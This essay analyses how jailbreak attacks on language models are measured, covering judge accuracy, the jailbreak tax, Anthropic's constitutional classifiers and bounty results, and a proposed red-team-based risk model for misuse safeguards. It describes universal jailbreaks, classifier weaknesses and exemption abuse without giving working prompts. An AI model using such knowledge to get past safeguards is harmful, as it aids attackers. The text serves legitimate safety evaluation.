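Real judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which judges often marked one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful. When that team scored an attack with fixed rules, its measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

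### How accurate the judges are

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four automated judges on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. One judge was a classifier trained for the task as part of HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark. The other three were small chat models instructed to grade the responses.

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, so it is the same thing as the TPR. Gao's figures imply that people rated about 45% of the responses harmful, and they also imply what success rate each judge would have reported:

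| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same responses could thus be reported as a 3% or a 53% success rate. Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, which works well for the classifier and lowers its figure from 53% to 44%. It doesn't help with the chat models, because they mainly err by missing harm. Superficial changes that left the harmful content intact also misled the chat models easily, reversing 57% to 100% of their correct "harmful" verdicts, depending on the model, compared with 3.4% of the classifier's.

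Gao used one dataset, small models and untuned instructions, so better judges surely exist. Still, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports a similar spread on a different set of human labels. Chat models with simple grading instructions had F1 scores from 0.07 to 0.58. F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

More careful methods do much better. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six published judging methods on two further sets of human-labeled responses, using the same chat model for the five methods that need one. The most accurate, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of responses in one set and 95% in the other, and wrongly counted about 6% and 4% of failed jailbreaks as successes. JailbreakBench's method, which asks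 for a single overall verdict, agreed with the labels on 85.5% of the second set, but more than a third of the responses it counted as successes were labeled failures.

Breaking the judgment into parts is therefore an improvement that any developer could adopt today, but it may still be too inaccurate for testing very strong safeguards. If 1% of attacks succeeded and a judge wrongly flagged 4% of the rest as successes, about four in five reported successes would be false. The problem would be smaller if most responses were plain refusals, since those are easier to label.

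*A Coin Flip for Safety* is much more pessimistic. The researchers ran five attacks on four openly available models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed that only 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful. On a balanced sample of these responses, four other judges on average did only slightly better than a coin flip.

One of those four was the HarmBench classifier, which was right about 90% of the time in Gao's test and 88% on one of Mu's datasets. Much of the difference probably arises because the researchers labelled only responses that had already triggered one judge, which left out the easy refusals and kept the confusing cases. Their result is therefore a poor estimate of how judges perform in general. But an attack that tries thousands of times and keeps the response the judge rates most harmful selects confusing cases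 in the same way, so the pessimistic figure may be the right one for such attacks.

Newer judges still produce different success rates. *MultiBreak* (2026) scored the same two models with two recent judges, and the rates differed by about 30%.

### Whether a jailbroken answer is any use

Most judges check whether a model complied with a harmful request, but not how good its answer was. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers could rate a response harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice.

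Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much attacks reduce the quality of answers. Checking instructions for a weapon takes rare expertise, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school maths problems. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

(BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

where BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy and JailUtil is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions that it agrees to answer. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. A tax of 91%, which one attack imposed, means that it solved only about 8% of those it answered.

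The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the attack. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, so a success rate is a poor guide to how useful the answers are. For most attacks, the tax was about the same on a larger and a smaller version of Llama.

This suggests that many people who get past a safeguard get bad answers, but jailbreaks seem to degrade more capable models less, which makes the finding less reassuring for developers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless science questions, mainly about biology. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible, and the strongest attack in the study lowered its score by only about 2%.

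The two studies used different models, attacks and questions, so it is hard to say exactly why they disagree about more capable models. Zhu and colleagues tested newer models and took most of their jailbreaks from experienced red teamers, so their results are more relevant to current products. But they tested only one company's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

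Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic recommend that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use) not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. That seems right for question answering, but there is less evidence either way for long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning, and a preliminary test on one long task found an average loss of 40%.

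If the tax keeps shrinking, an unchanged ASR will conceal a growing risk, because the attacks that succeed will more often produce correct answers.

### Finding a weakness without measuring it

Red teaming doesn't have to produce a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that it often serves as an "existence proof" that a system can misbehave in some way, with no attempt to measure how often. A jailbreak that an expert has confirmed shows that the safeguard doesn't stop everyone and gives engineers something specific to fix, regardless of how many tries the red team needed or how accurate its automated judge was.

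This is a good defence of red teaming, but it doesn't help a developer show that a safeguard works. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack may fail only because the red team was unlucky, short of time or not very skilled. To use failed attacks as evidence, the developer has to describe how hard the attackers tried and explain why real attackers would do no better, which raises the questions about threat models and measurement again.

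Existence proofs are also little help in choosing between safeguards. If red teams eventually break two classifiers, a developer still needs to know which one took more effort to break. Developers publish success rates and compare them. Chouldechova and colleagues' requirements cover such comparisons, including OpenAI's report that Astra resists more prompt injections than an earlier model.

### Better reporting and new science

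Testers could fix many of the faults in published success rates with existing methods. They could state how many tries each goal got and what counted as success. They could also check every prompt against the policy it is supposed to violate, give plain prompts as many tries as the jailbreaks, and publish the judge's error rates separately for each system. Measuring those error rates takes the most work, because people have to label a sample of responses from every system, but Gao's whole dataset had only 596 responses.

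Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they release. Other people usually can't fix this later unless the testers kept detailed logs. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five automated judges agreed, and it saved every judge's verdict so that the result can be recalculated under a different rule. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) discloses that its judge missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks. Since testers can already report this sort of detail, a company that omits it when publishing a success rate can't blame immature science.

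Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, recommend reporting more than one number. They tested 13 attacks and 5 defences on several measures, including how consistently an attack works from run to run, and their conclusions often differed from what the attack success rate (ASR) alone would suggest.

Other faults are harder to fix. One is that people don't fully agree on what makes a response harmful, and careful reporting can't make them agree. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Their reliability score was 0.88 for whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 for whether it legitimised the harm and 0.63 for whether it enabled the harm, which is the judgment closest to uplift.

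Nobody outside the AI companies knows what a realistic distribution of harmful goals looks like, partly because the companies hold the records of what people ask their models to do. Even those records are incomplete, because skilled attackers disguise harmful requests as innocent ones.

The most basic difficulty is that an attack can only establish a lower bound on a system's vulnerability. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, explain that researchers on image classifiers could sometimes also prove an upper bound, meaning that no attack of a given kind could do more than a certain amount of damage. Those proofs were hard to extend even to large image datasets, and language models are bigger and accept a far wider range of inputs.

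Schwinn and colleagues also warned that automated attacks made models look more robust than they were, because human jailbreakers still did better. That gap has since narrowed, and the strongest attack Zhu and colleagues tested was automated. A better attack raises the minimum estimate of a system's vulnerability but doesn't establish a maximum. For now, developers have to estimate the maximum from how long capable people have tried and failed to break the system.

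## Anthropic's 2025 argument for its biological weapons safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 along with an argument that its safeguards against biological weapons were sufficient. Much of the evidence was a record of how long capable people had tried to break similar safeguards and how rarely they had succeeded.

### How the classifiers learn what to block

The safeguards grew out of *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study by Anthropic researchers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as strategies that reliably work on the vast majority of questions in a field. They reasoned that someone without scientific training needs detailed, correct answers at every stage of making a weapon and can't tell when an answer is wrong. A jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of little use to such a person, while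 a universal jailbreak in effect removes the safeguards.

The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, the list for chemical weapons permits explaining school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safeguards writes many questions and answers in every category. The researchers then translate, reword and disguise these examples in the style of known jailbreaks, and mix in harmless text from contractors. They train two classifiers on the result, one that checks what the user types and another that checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off.

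Including the permitted categories in the classifiers' training improved robustness by more than 40%. The researchers set each classifier's sensitivity according to how much harmless traffic it may block, so a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry has to run at a low sensitivity.

### Three tests of the same kind of defence

For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks over two months (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained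 answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant got answers to six across all their reports.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. One report also seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a software fault that had let a little more of each answer through after the classifier flagged it. They didn't count this against the classifiers, which is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but an attacker would still have got the answers.

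The second test used newer classifiers that needed less compute and were trained to block chemical weapons content. The researchers tried 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time when the model had only its ordinary refusal training, and 4.4% of the time when the classifiers were added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Running them took 23.7% more compute. Chemists would notice the classifiers more than other users, since they wrongly flagged 26% of a set of difficult but harmless chemistry questions.

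The third test was a public challenge in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web post about the research, reports that the 339 people who got past the first question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did over the next two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It published these results within days of the challenge ending and paid the four a total of $55,000.

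### Why the tests disagree

The tests measured different things on different systems. The often-repeated result, that red teamers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, comes from the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The small increase in refusals was measured on the later classifiers, which the invited red teamers had not attacked. The paper's abstract distinguishes the two systems, but a hurried reader could easily combine the best figure from each and conclude that a single system had been shown to achieve both.

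The machine-generated test counts single attempts, while both human tests count people who answered every question. A system can let through 440 of 10,000 prompts without any of them being a universal jailbreak, and Sharma and colleagues found that none of the techniques in those prompts worked on all ten questions. People can also adapt to the defence, unlike fixed prompts, and the challenge helped them do so by giving feedback from an automated grader throughout. The invited red teamers got one retry after learning which of their answers had passed. Anthropic points out that real attackers would have no such grader, and that it left the classifiers unchanged all week when it would normally have repaired them, but real attackers can also take longer than a week.

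The measured success rate also depends on the choice of prompts. With refusal training alone, 86% of the machine-generated prompts succeeded against Claude, but only about 14% of a sample of the red teamers' prompts did. The researchers had kept only machine-generated prompts that worked on an unguarded model, whereas most of the red teamers' prompts failed even on an unguarded model. Adding the prototype's classifiers cut the 14% to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore reduced successes by a factor of about 20 on the machine-generated prompts and 28 on the red teamers' prompts, a much more consistent result than the raw rates.

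The two human tests may not conflict. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, as in the challenge, there is about a 28% chance that they would find none in the 4,720 hours of the earlier test. If all four people who finished the challenge count as successes, that chance falls below 1%. Both calculations assume equally strong systems and equally skilled attackers. Whether the tests conflict therefore depends on how Anthropic distinguished universal jailbreaks from other successful ones.

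The software developer Simon Willison objected to that line when the study came out, writing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. Sharma and colleagues did publish the partial successes: nine reports got usable answers to more than six of the ten questions, by the half-detail standard. They also made a rough estimate of what partial success is worth. Suppose a weapon takes many steps, and a failure at any of them ends the project. With an unguarded model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. The best red teamer's results suggest that an attacker facing the classifiers would get full help on 60% of steps and partial help, with a 50% chance of success, on the rest:

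0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The gap between 0.95 and 0.77 compounds with each step. For a 50-step process, Sharma and colleagues report that the classifiers reduce the chance of success about 100,000-fold. They call the model illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the number of steps. With the same averages, the reduction for ten steps is only about eightfold. The model also leaves out the possibility that an attacker will ask again after a failed step. The calculation is a reasonable answer to Willison for long processes in which errors are hard to recover from, but a weak one for short processes or attackers willing to keep trying.

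### The standard Anthropic set itself

Anthropic's safety framework at the time sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 was that capable but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

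The framework required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interprets this as a requirement to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone acquire and use a biological weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It measures harm against what attackers could do with the tools of 2023. It sets no numerical target, on the grounds that there are no solid real-world statistics for estimating the risk.

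Anthropic openly makes the argument from missing methods here, and it is a good reason not to state a probability of catastrophe. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic set no measurable minimum for "significant obstacles". Anthropic could have required, for example, that skilled red teamers need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, without knowing how often terrorists try to use chatbots. The company acknowledges that stricter interpretations are possible but rejects them as disproportionately burdensome.

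The framework also listed seven criteria. The published report is a redacted version of an internal one, and its support for the criteria varies a lot:

| Criterion | Published support | Basis | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Outline of who might attack and how much help they would need | Judgement, after consulting experts | The detailed threats |
| Defence in depth | List of the layers of protection | Description | Not stated |
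| Red teaming | Results for earlier classifiers and block rates for new ones | Measurement, plus a judgement that earlier results carry over | The number and details of jailbreaks found before release |
| Rapid repair | A retraining experiment | Measurement of the retraining, estimates of the time to deploy it | Not stated |
| Monitoring | List of developments to watch | Judgement | Not stated |
| Trusted users | Outline of how Anthropic vets customers who are exempt from the classifiers | Judgement | Not stated |
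| Third-party environments, such as other companies' cloud services | None | Outsiders can't assess it | Everything |

The framework required evidence for monitoring to be specified in advance. The report lists seven things to monitor, including black markets for jailbreaks and the number of active bounty hunters, but sets no threshold for any of them. It describes its possible responses as examples rather than commitments.

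### What Anthropic measured before release

Anthropic relied first on the public challenge for its red-teaming evidence. The four people who finished needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Getting the eighth answer after the first seven took at least three more hours. This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks had become hard to find, at a time when many other models were vulnerable to ones that anyone could look up.

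Anthropic acknowledges gaps between that evidence and the product. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to refuse less, so they might be weaker. The challenge used chemical questions, while the new classifiers covered biology. And 50 hours is not long for someone who expects to spend months on a weapon. The argument also has to assume that few would-be attackers are skilled jailbreakers and that Anthropic would soon fix whatever jailbreaks the skilled ones found.

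Anthropic ran automated tests on the release candidate to connect the old results to the new system. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attempts that combined known jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked every exchange from an internal trial about planning an attack. They blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of two public sets of biology questions, but those figures are weak evidence either way because the sets' creators had left out the most dangerous material.

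The most useful comparison used successful attacks from the earlier bounty programme. The system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming blocked 93.1% of them, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. The comparison probably favours the release candidate, because people developed the attacks against an early version of the older system and the stored attacks weren't adapted to the new one. A new round of human red teaming would be the proper test. Anthropic ran one, but reports only that red teamers found "several jailbreaking methods", that most of these produced poor answers, and that the company had fixes for them.

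Anthropic tested rapid repair with about 16,000 red-team prompts, which it split by date. It asked a language model to write variations on the earlier attacks and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took one or two hours, although deploying a new classifier could take days.

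Splitting the attacks by date was sensible, because it imitates defending against attacks that haven't happened yet. But both halves came from the same programme, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than a new attack would. Anthropic accepts that some attacks will need new kinds of defence, which could take weeks or months to build.

### The uplift trial

The report's appendix describes an experiment on whether a jailbroken model helps amateurs. Twenty-four people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. Eight had only internet search, eight also had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

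The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two groups. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the jailbreak group and the search group, even though technical problems had led it to give the jailbreak group an extra day. It concluded that this jailbreak made the model much less capable, and warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same.

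This is one of the few published experiments with all the comparisons needed for an efficacy argument, but it is very small. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 13 points out of 100, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups of eight would extend about 14 points either way, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. The trial also measured the value of only one jailbreak and did not measure how hard it is to find a better one. Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest jailbreak barely weakened a newer Claude model, which makes it hard to rely on this part of the argument today.

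### The judgement that it all suffices

Anthropic combined this evidence by going through seven ways an attacker might get sustained help. The most important, in its view, was a publicly known universal jailbreak that preserves most of the model's abilities. It predicted that such jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic gave no calculation for this figure, which appears to be an informed guess based on how hard jailbreaks are to find and how quickly it expected to fix them.

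Whether one day in ten is reassuring depends on how attackers would use the model. Someone who needs advice every few days for months would keep losing access, but one day is enough for someone who can get a complete plan in one sitting. Anthropic considers sustained help far more important, and it provisionally excluded short interactions from its main analysis while admitting that it wasn't confident about them. The argument rests heavily on this assumption, but the detailed threat models that would support it are internal, since publishing them could guide people to the most promising routes to a biological weapon. Outsiders can therefore check the measurements but not the assumption that makes them sufficient.

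The other six ways include buying a private jailbreak, abusing a trusted customer's exemption and stealing the model. Anthropic judged each unlikely but gave no numbers.

### Counting the jailbreaks

Eight months later, Anthropic's researchers published the kind of counts that the May report had left out. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems in bounty programmes with eight target questions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. This measure partly addresses Willison's objection because it includes attacks that are not universal.

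| System | Red-team queries | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Refusals of real traffic | Computing cost (previous design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 in the bounty | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

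The previous design has separate classifiers for questions and answers, as in the 2025 study. People found four universal jailbreaks for it, after an average of 27 hours. The classifiers were protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had used for its bounty before the release of Opus 4, so these four may be among the jailbreaks mentioned in the May report, which gives no count.

An exchange classifier reads the answer alongside the question, since some answers look harmless on their own. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. The two-stage system reduces compute by sending only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the production system, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

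The savings are large and well documented, but the gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. If the production system were no better than the previous design, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Query counts are also an imperfect measure of effort, because a red teamer who automates the search sends many more queries per hour. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours on the production system, less than half the time that went into the public challenge.

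According to a more worrying footnote, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The count of zero universal jailbreaks for the production system may therefore partly reflect who was looking for them.

### The forecast nine months on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, revisits the argument for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. Its prediction had allowed for one to be publicly known on one day in five to ten, so this part of the forecast held comfortably. Few developers make a claim about real use that could turn out wrong and then publish the outcome, as Anthropic did here.

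Anthropic would probably have noticed a public jailbreak, since by definition an internet search can find one. It knows much less about private jailbreaks. The firms it pays to watch hidden forums found none, but Anthropic says it can't tell whether none existed or the firms failed to get into the forums where people shared them.

The other half of the forecast, that Anthropic would repair jailbreaks quickly, was less accurate. Bounty hunters and outside red teamers did find jailbreaks, and Anthropic writes that these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". The most recent was still unrepaired. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but it doesn't say how many days the repairs took, and readers can't judge the original argument without that figure. Reporting it would require no new research, though Anthropic may have worried that attackers would learn how long a jailbreak lasts.

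Two of the safeguards had also changed by 2026. In 2025 Anthropic had described offline monitoring, in which slower and more accurate classifiers review conversations afterwards, as an important backstop and a way to measure how often jailbreaks succeed. It later made this a lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on, which left it more dependent on people reporting the jailbreaks they find. More users were also exempt from the classifiers. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users, a few hundred other users had exemptions, and a version for the US government ran without the classifiers for people with security clearances. Anthropic now called abuse of an exemption unlikely "though not implausible".

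The consequences of a successful jailbreak are uncertain too. In a trial with Claude Opus 4, amateurs using a version without safeguards scored 63% on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial with the more capable Opus 4.6 because it already applied the stricter safeguards to that model. It reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the stricter safeguards. That makes sense for choosing safeguards, but it makes the remaining risk harder to estimate.

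Anthropic concludes that its models' contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons is "very low but not negligible", and that it has made a "sufficiently strong case" that its safeguards are adequate. It redacted its entire discussion of one way an attacker might get help, a section on safeguards, and several details about exemptions and the bounty programme.

### Who decides that the case is strong

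Anthropic's February 2026 framework calls for a strong argument instead of the seven criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument is strong, and that a company can always convince itself if enough depends on it. The objection also applies to the 2025 report, in which Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and concluded that it had complied. But fixed criteria at least let outsiders notice when support for one of them was missing.

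thezvi also raises a possible reply, which is that the alternative may be a government with an arbitrary veto over new models. Independent reviewers would be a more modest remedy, and Anthropic's new framework requires them in certain circumstances. For the February report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the risk of AI automating research, not the chemical and biological section. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research nonprofit FAR.AI have all red-teamed versions of the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank them for it, but don't report what each of them found.

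## A proposed method for turning red-team results into a risk estimate

In May 2025, Anthropic set no numerical target for its biological safeguards because it saw no solid statistics for estimating the risk. That month, Clymer and colleagues published a method for estimating it that uses expert judgement where data are lacking. Three of the six authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

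In the proposed method, a hypothetical developer wants to defend the single claim that, with its safeguards in place, an AI assistant adds less than a stated amount of expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and could be measured in deaths per year or money.

### Defining the threat

The developer first converts a verbal risk level from its safety framework into a numerical threshold. Experts then narrow a broad danger, such as cyber offence, to one specific route to harm. The attacker in the example works alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

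These definitions make the calculation manageable, but they leave out trained specialists, well-funded groups and any harm that takes only an afternoon to carry out. The developer has to argue separately that its assistant adds no significant risk in these cases, and the only evidence offered is experts' interpretation of capability tests. Clymer and colleagues say this argument is hard to make for threats that need only a few requests, because the developer would have no time to react.

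### Measuring the effort

Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that covers what someone taking this route would need to ask. Red teamers then try to get the requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). Each red teamer's results give a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent evading safeguards. A success rate alone would not distinguish a safeguard that fails after an afternoon from one that fails after two months.

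The developer makes the red team's job easier than a real attacker's, so that any error overstates the risk. Red teamers can take the requests in any order, learn their score after each submission, and buy jailbreaks from other people. Contractors earn a bonus for doing well and hold no shares in the company, because a shareholder might want the release to go ahead.

Account bans need separate treatment, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to look for weaknesses. During the main test, the developer tells red teamers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score instead of banning them. A second red team works out how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks on new accounts. This improves on most published jailbreak tests, which ignore bans, and requires no new science.

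### Converting effort into risk

The uplift model is a formula that combines the red team's curves with six other inputs.

| Input | Symbol | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | a | Experts' estimates |
| Damage if an attempt succeeds | D | Experts' estimates |
| How long attackers persist | f(t) | Experts' estimates |
| Chance of success after time t with no assistant | p_none(t) | Experts' estimates |
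| Chance of success after time t with an unguarded assistant | p_pre(t) | Experts' estimates, informed by capability tests |
| Requests an attacker makes per day | Q | Experts' estimates, informed by capability tests |
| Time needed to evade safeguards for r requests | E(r) | The red team |

The risk in any scenario is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the average chance of success:

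R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The assistant's uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The printed formula for the second of these uses p_pre where the definitions call for p_none, apparently by mistake.)

That leaves the chance of success with the guarded assistant, p_post, which nobody can observe. Clymer and colleagues derive it by assuming that attackers make the same requests as they would without safeguards, in the same order, but take longer:

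p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

If 90 requests take 90 days with an unguarded assistant, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 90 days, an attacker needs 180 days to make the progress they would otherwise make in 90.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten people a year make a serious attempt, and each gives up if they haven't succeeded after 180 days. A successful attempt kills 1,000 people. The chance of success within 180 days is 0.1% with no assistant and 1% with an unguarded one. Within 90 days, the chance with an unguarded assistant is 0.2%. Attackers want one answer a day, and the red team needs an average of one extra day to get each answer past the safeguards. Attackers therefore get as many answers in 180 days with the guarded assistant as in 90 days with the unguarded one, so their chance of success is 0.2%.

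With no assistant, the expected number of deaths is 10 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 10 a year. With the guarded assistant it is 20, so the uplift is 10 extra deaths a year. This is below the developer's threshold of 20, so the developer can release the assistant.

Now change the number of attempts tenfold in each direction:

| Attempts per year | Deaths added by the unguarded assistant | Deaths added by the guarded assistant | Below the threshold of 20 with safeguards? |
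|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | Yes |
| 100 | 900 | 100 | No |

With the same red-team results, the same safeguards pass easily in the first row, where the developer wouldn't need them, and fail badly in the last. But they remove 89% of the added risk in every row, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of that percentage. A developer that doesn't know how many attackers exist can therefore still estimate how much of the added risk its safeguards remove, but it can't tell whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

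### Checking again after release

Red-team results from before release can go out of date quickly, because far more people can look for weaknesses and share what they find after release. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is available. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

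Clymer and colleagues test whether a month is fast enough by simulating a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Novices start their attempts at random times, and then a universal jailbreak appears that makes the assistant behave as if it had no safeguards. Risk rises quickly before levelling off at a higher rate. With the example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold.

The three-month figure depends on those settings, and the paper describes the choice of a month as arbitrary. The estimate also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is public and widely noticed. Anthropic's experience suggests that repairs can also take longer than planned. The promise to restrict access makes the deadline credible, but keeping that promise is expensive for a company.

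### How the method relates to AISI's principles

The safety case follows the five steps in AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published three months earlier. Red-team tests supply the evidence AISI asks for, and repeated testing after release serves as the regular reassessment.

Many of the rules for the red team also come from the principles. A developer should be able to state who the red teamers were, what skills, access and information they had, and what they stood to gain from succeeding. These details are easy to report, and without them a failed attack is very weak evidence that the safeguards work.

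The uplift model is the main addition. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as a way to connect such tests to decisions about deployment. The example is weaker on independence than AISI's principles, which call for third-party involvement, because the hypothetical developer hires its own contractors. The only support given for several central claims in the safety case is "Expert assessment", and a company could get nearly any answer it wanted by choosing agreeable experts. These claims include that the requests are representative and that the uplift model errs on the side of caution.

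### How many people would try

The number of attempts is probably the weakest input. Attempts at mass harm by lone novices are rare and often secret, so experts have few cases to learn from, and their estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. A developer's records of blocked requests might narrow the range a little, but they include requests from students, novelists and people testing the filters as well as from attackers.

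Clymer and colleagues also assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, so they use the same number of attempts with or without it. This could understate the risk, because an assistant that makes a project look feasible might tempt people who would never have started. If the guarded assistant in the example raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15, the expected toll would rise from 20 to 30 and the uplift would double from 10 to 20, with no change in the red team's results.

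Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but reply that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. This works only up to a point, because a developer who picks the cautious end of every range may end up with an estimate so high that no useful product could pass. They themselves warn about "crying wolf".

### How well red teamers stand in for attackers

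The safety case requires red teamers to be more skilled, on average, than novice attackers, and paid specialists probably are. But novices can use jailbreaks that someone else finds and shares, so the best outside attacker may matter more than the average one. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by having the red team search the internet and black markets throughout deployment. The red team would still miss jailbreaks that circulate privately, and bounty programmes can miss what other people find, as Anthropic's did with its two-stage system.

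The error could be large. In the invented example, suppose that real attackers need only a tenth of a day to get each answer, instead of the red team's full day. They would then get about 164 answers in 180 days instead of 90. If 164 days with an unguarded assistant gives a 0.8% chance of success, the uplift rises from 10 deaths a year to 70, well over the threshold. Attackers could also save time by using the assistant only for the few questions where it helps most, which the assumption of identical requests rules out.

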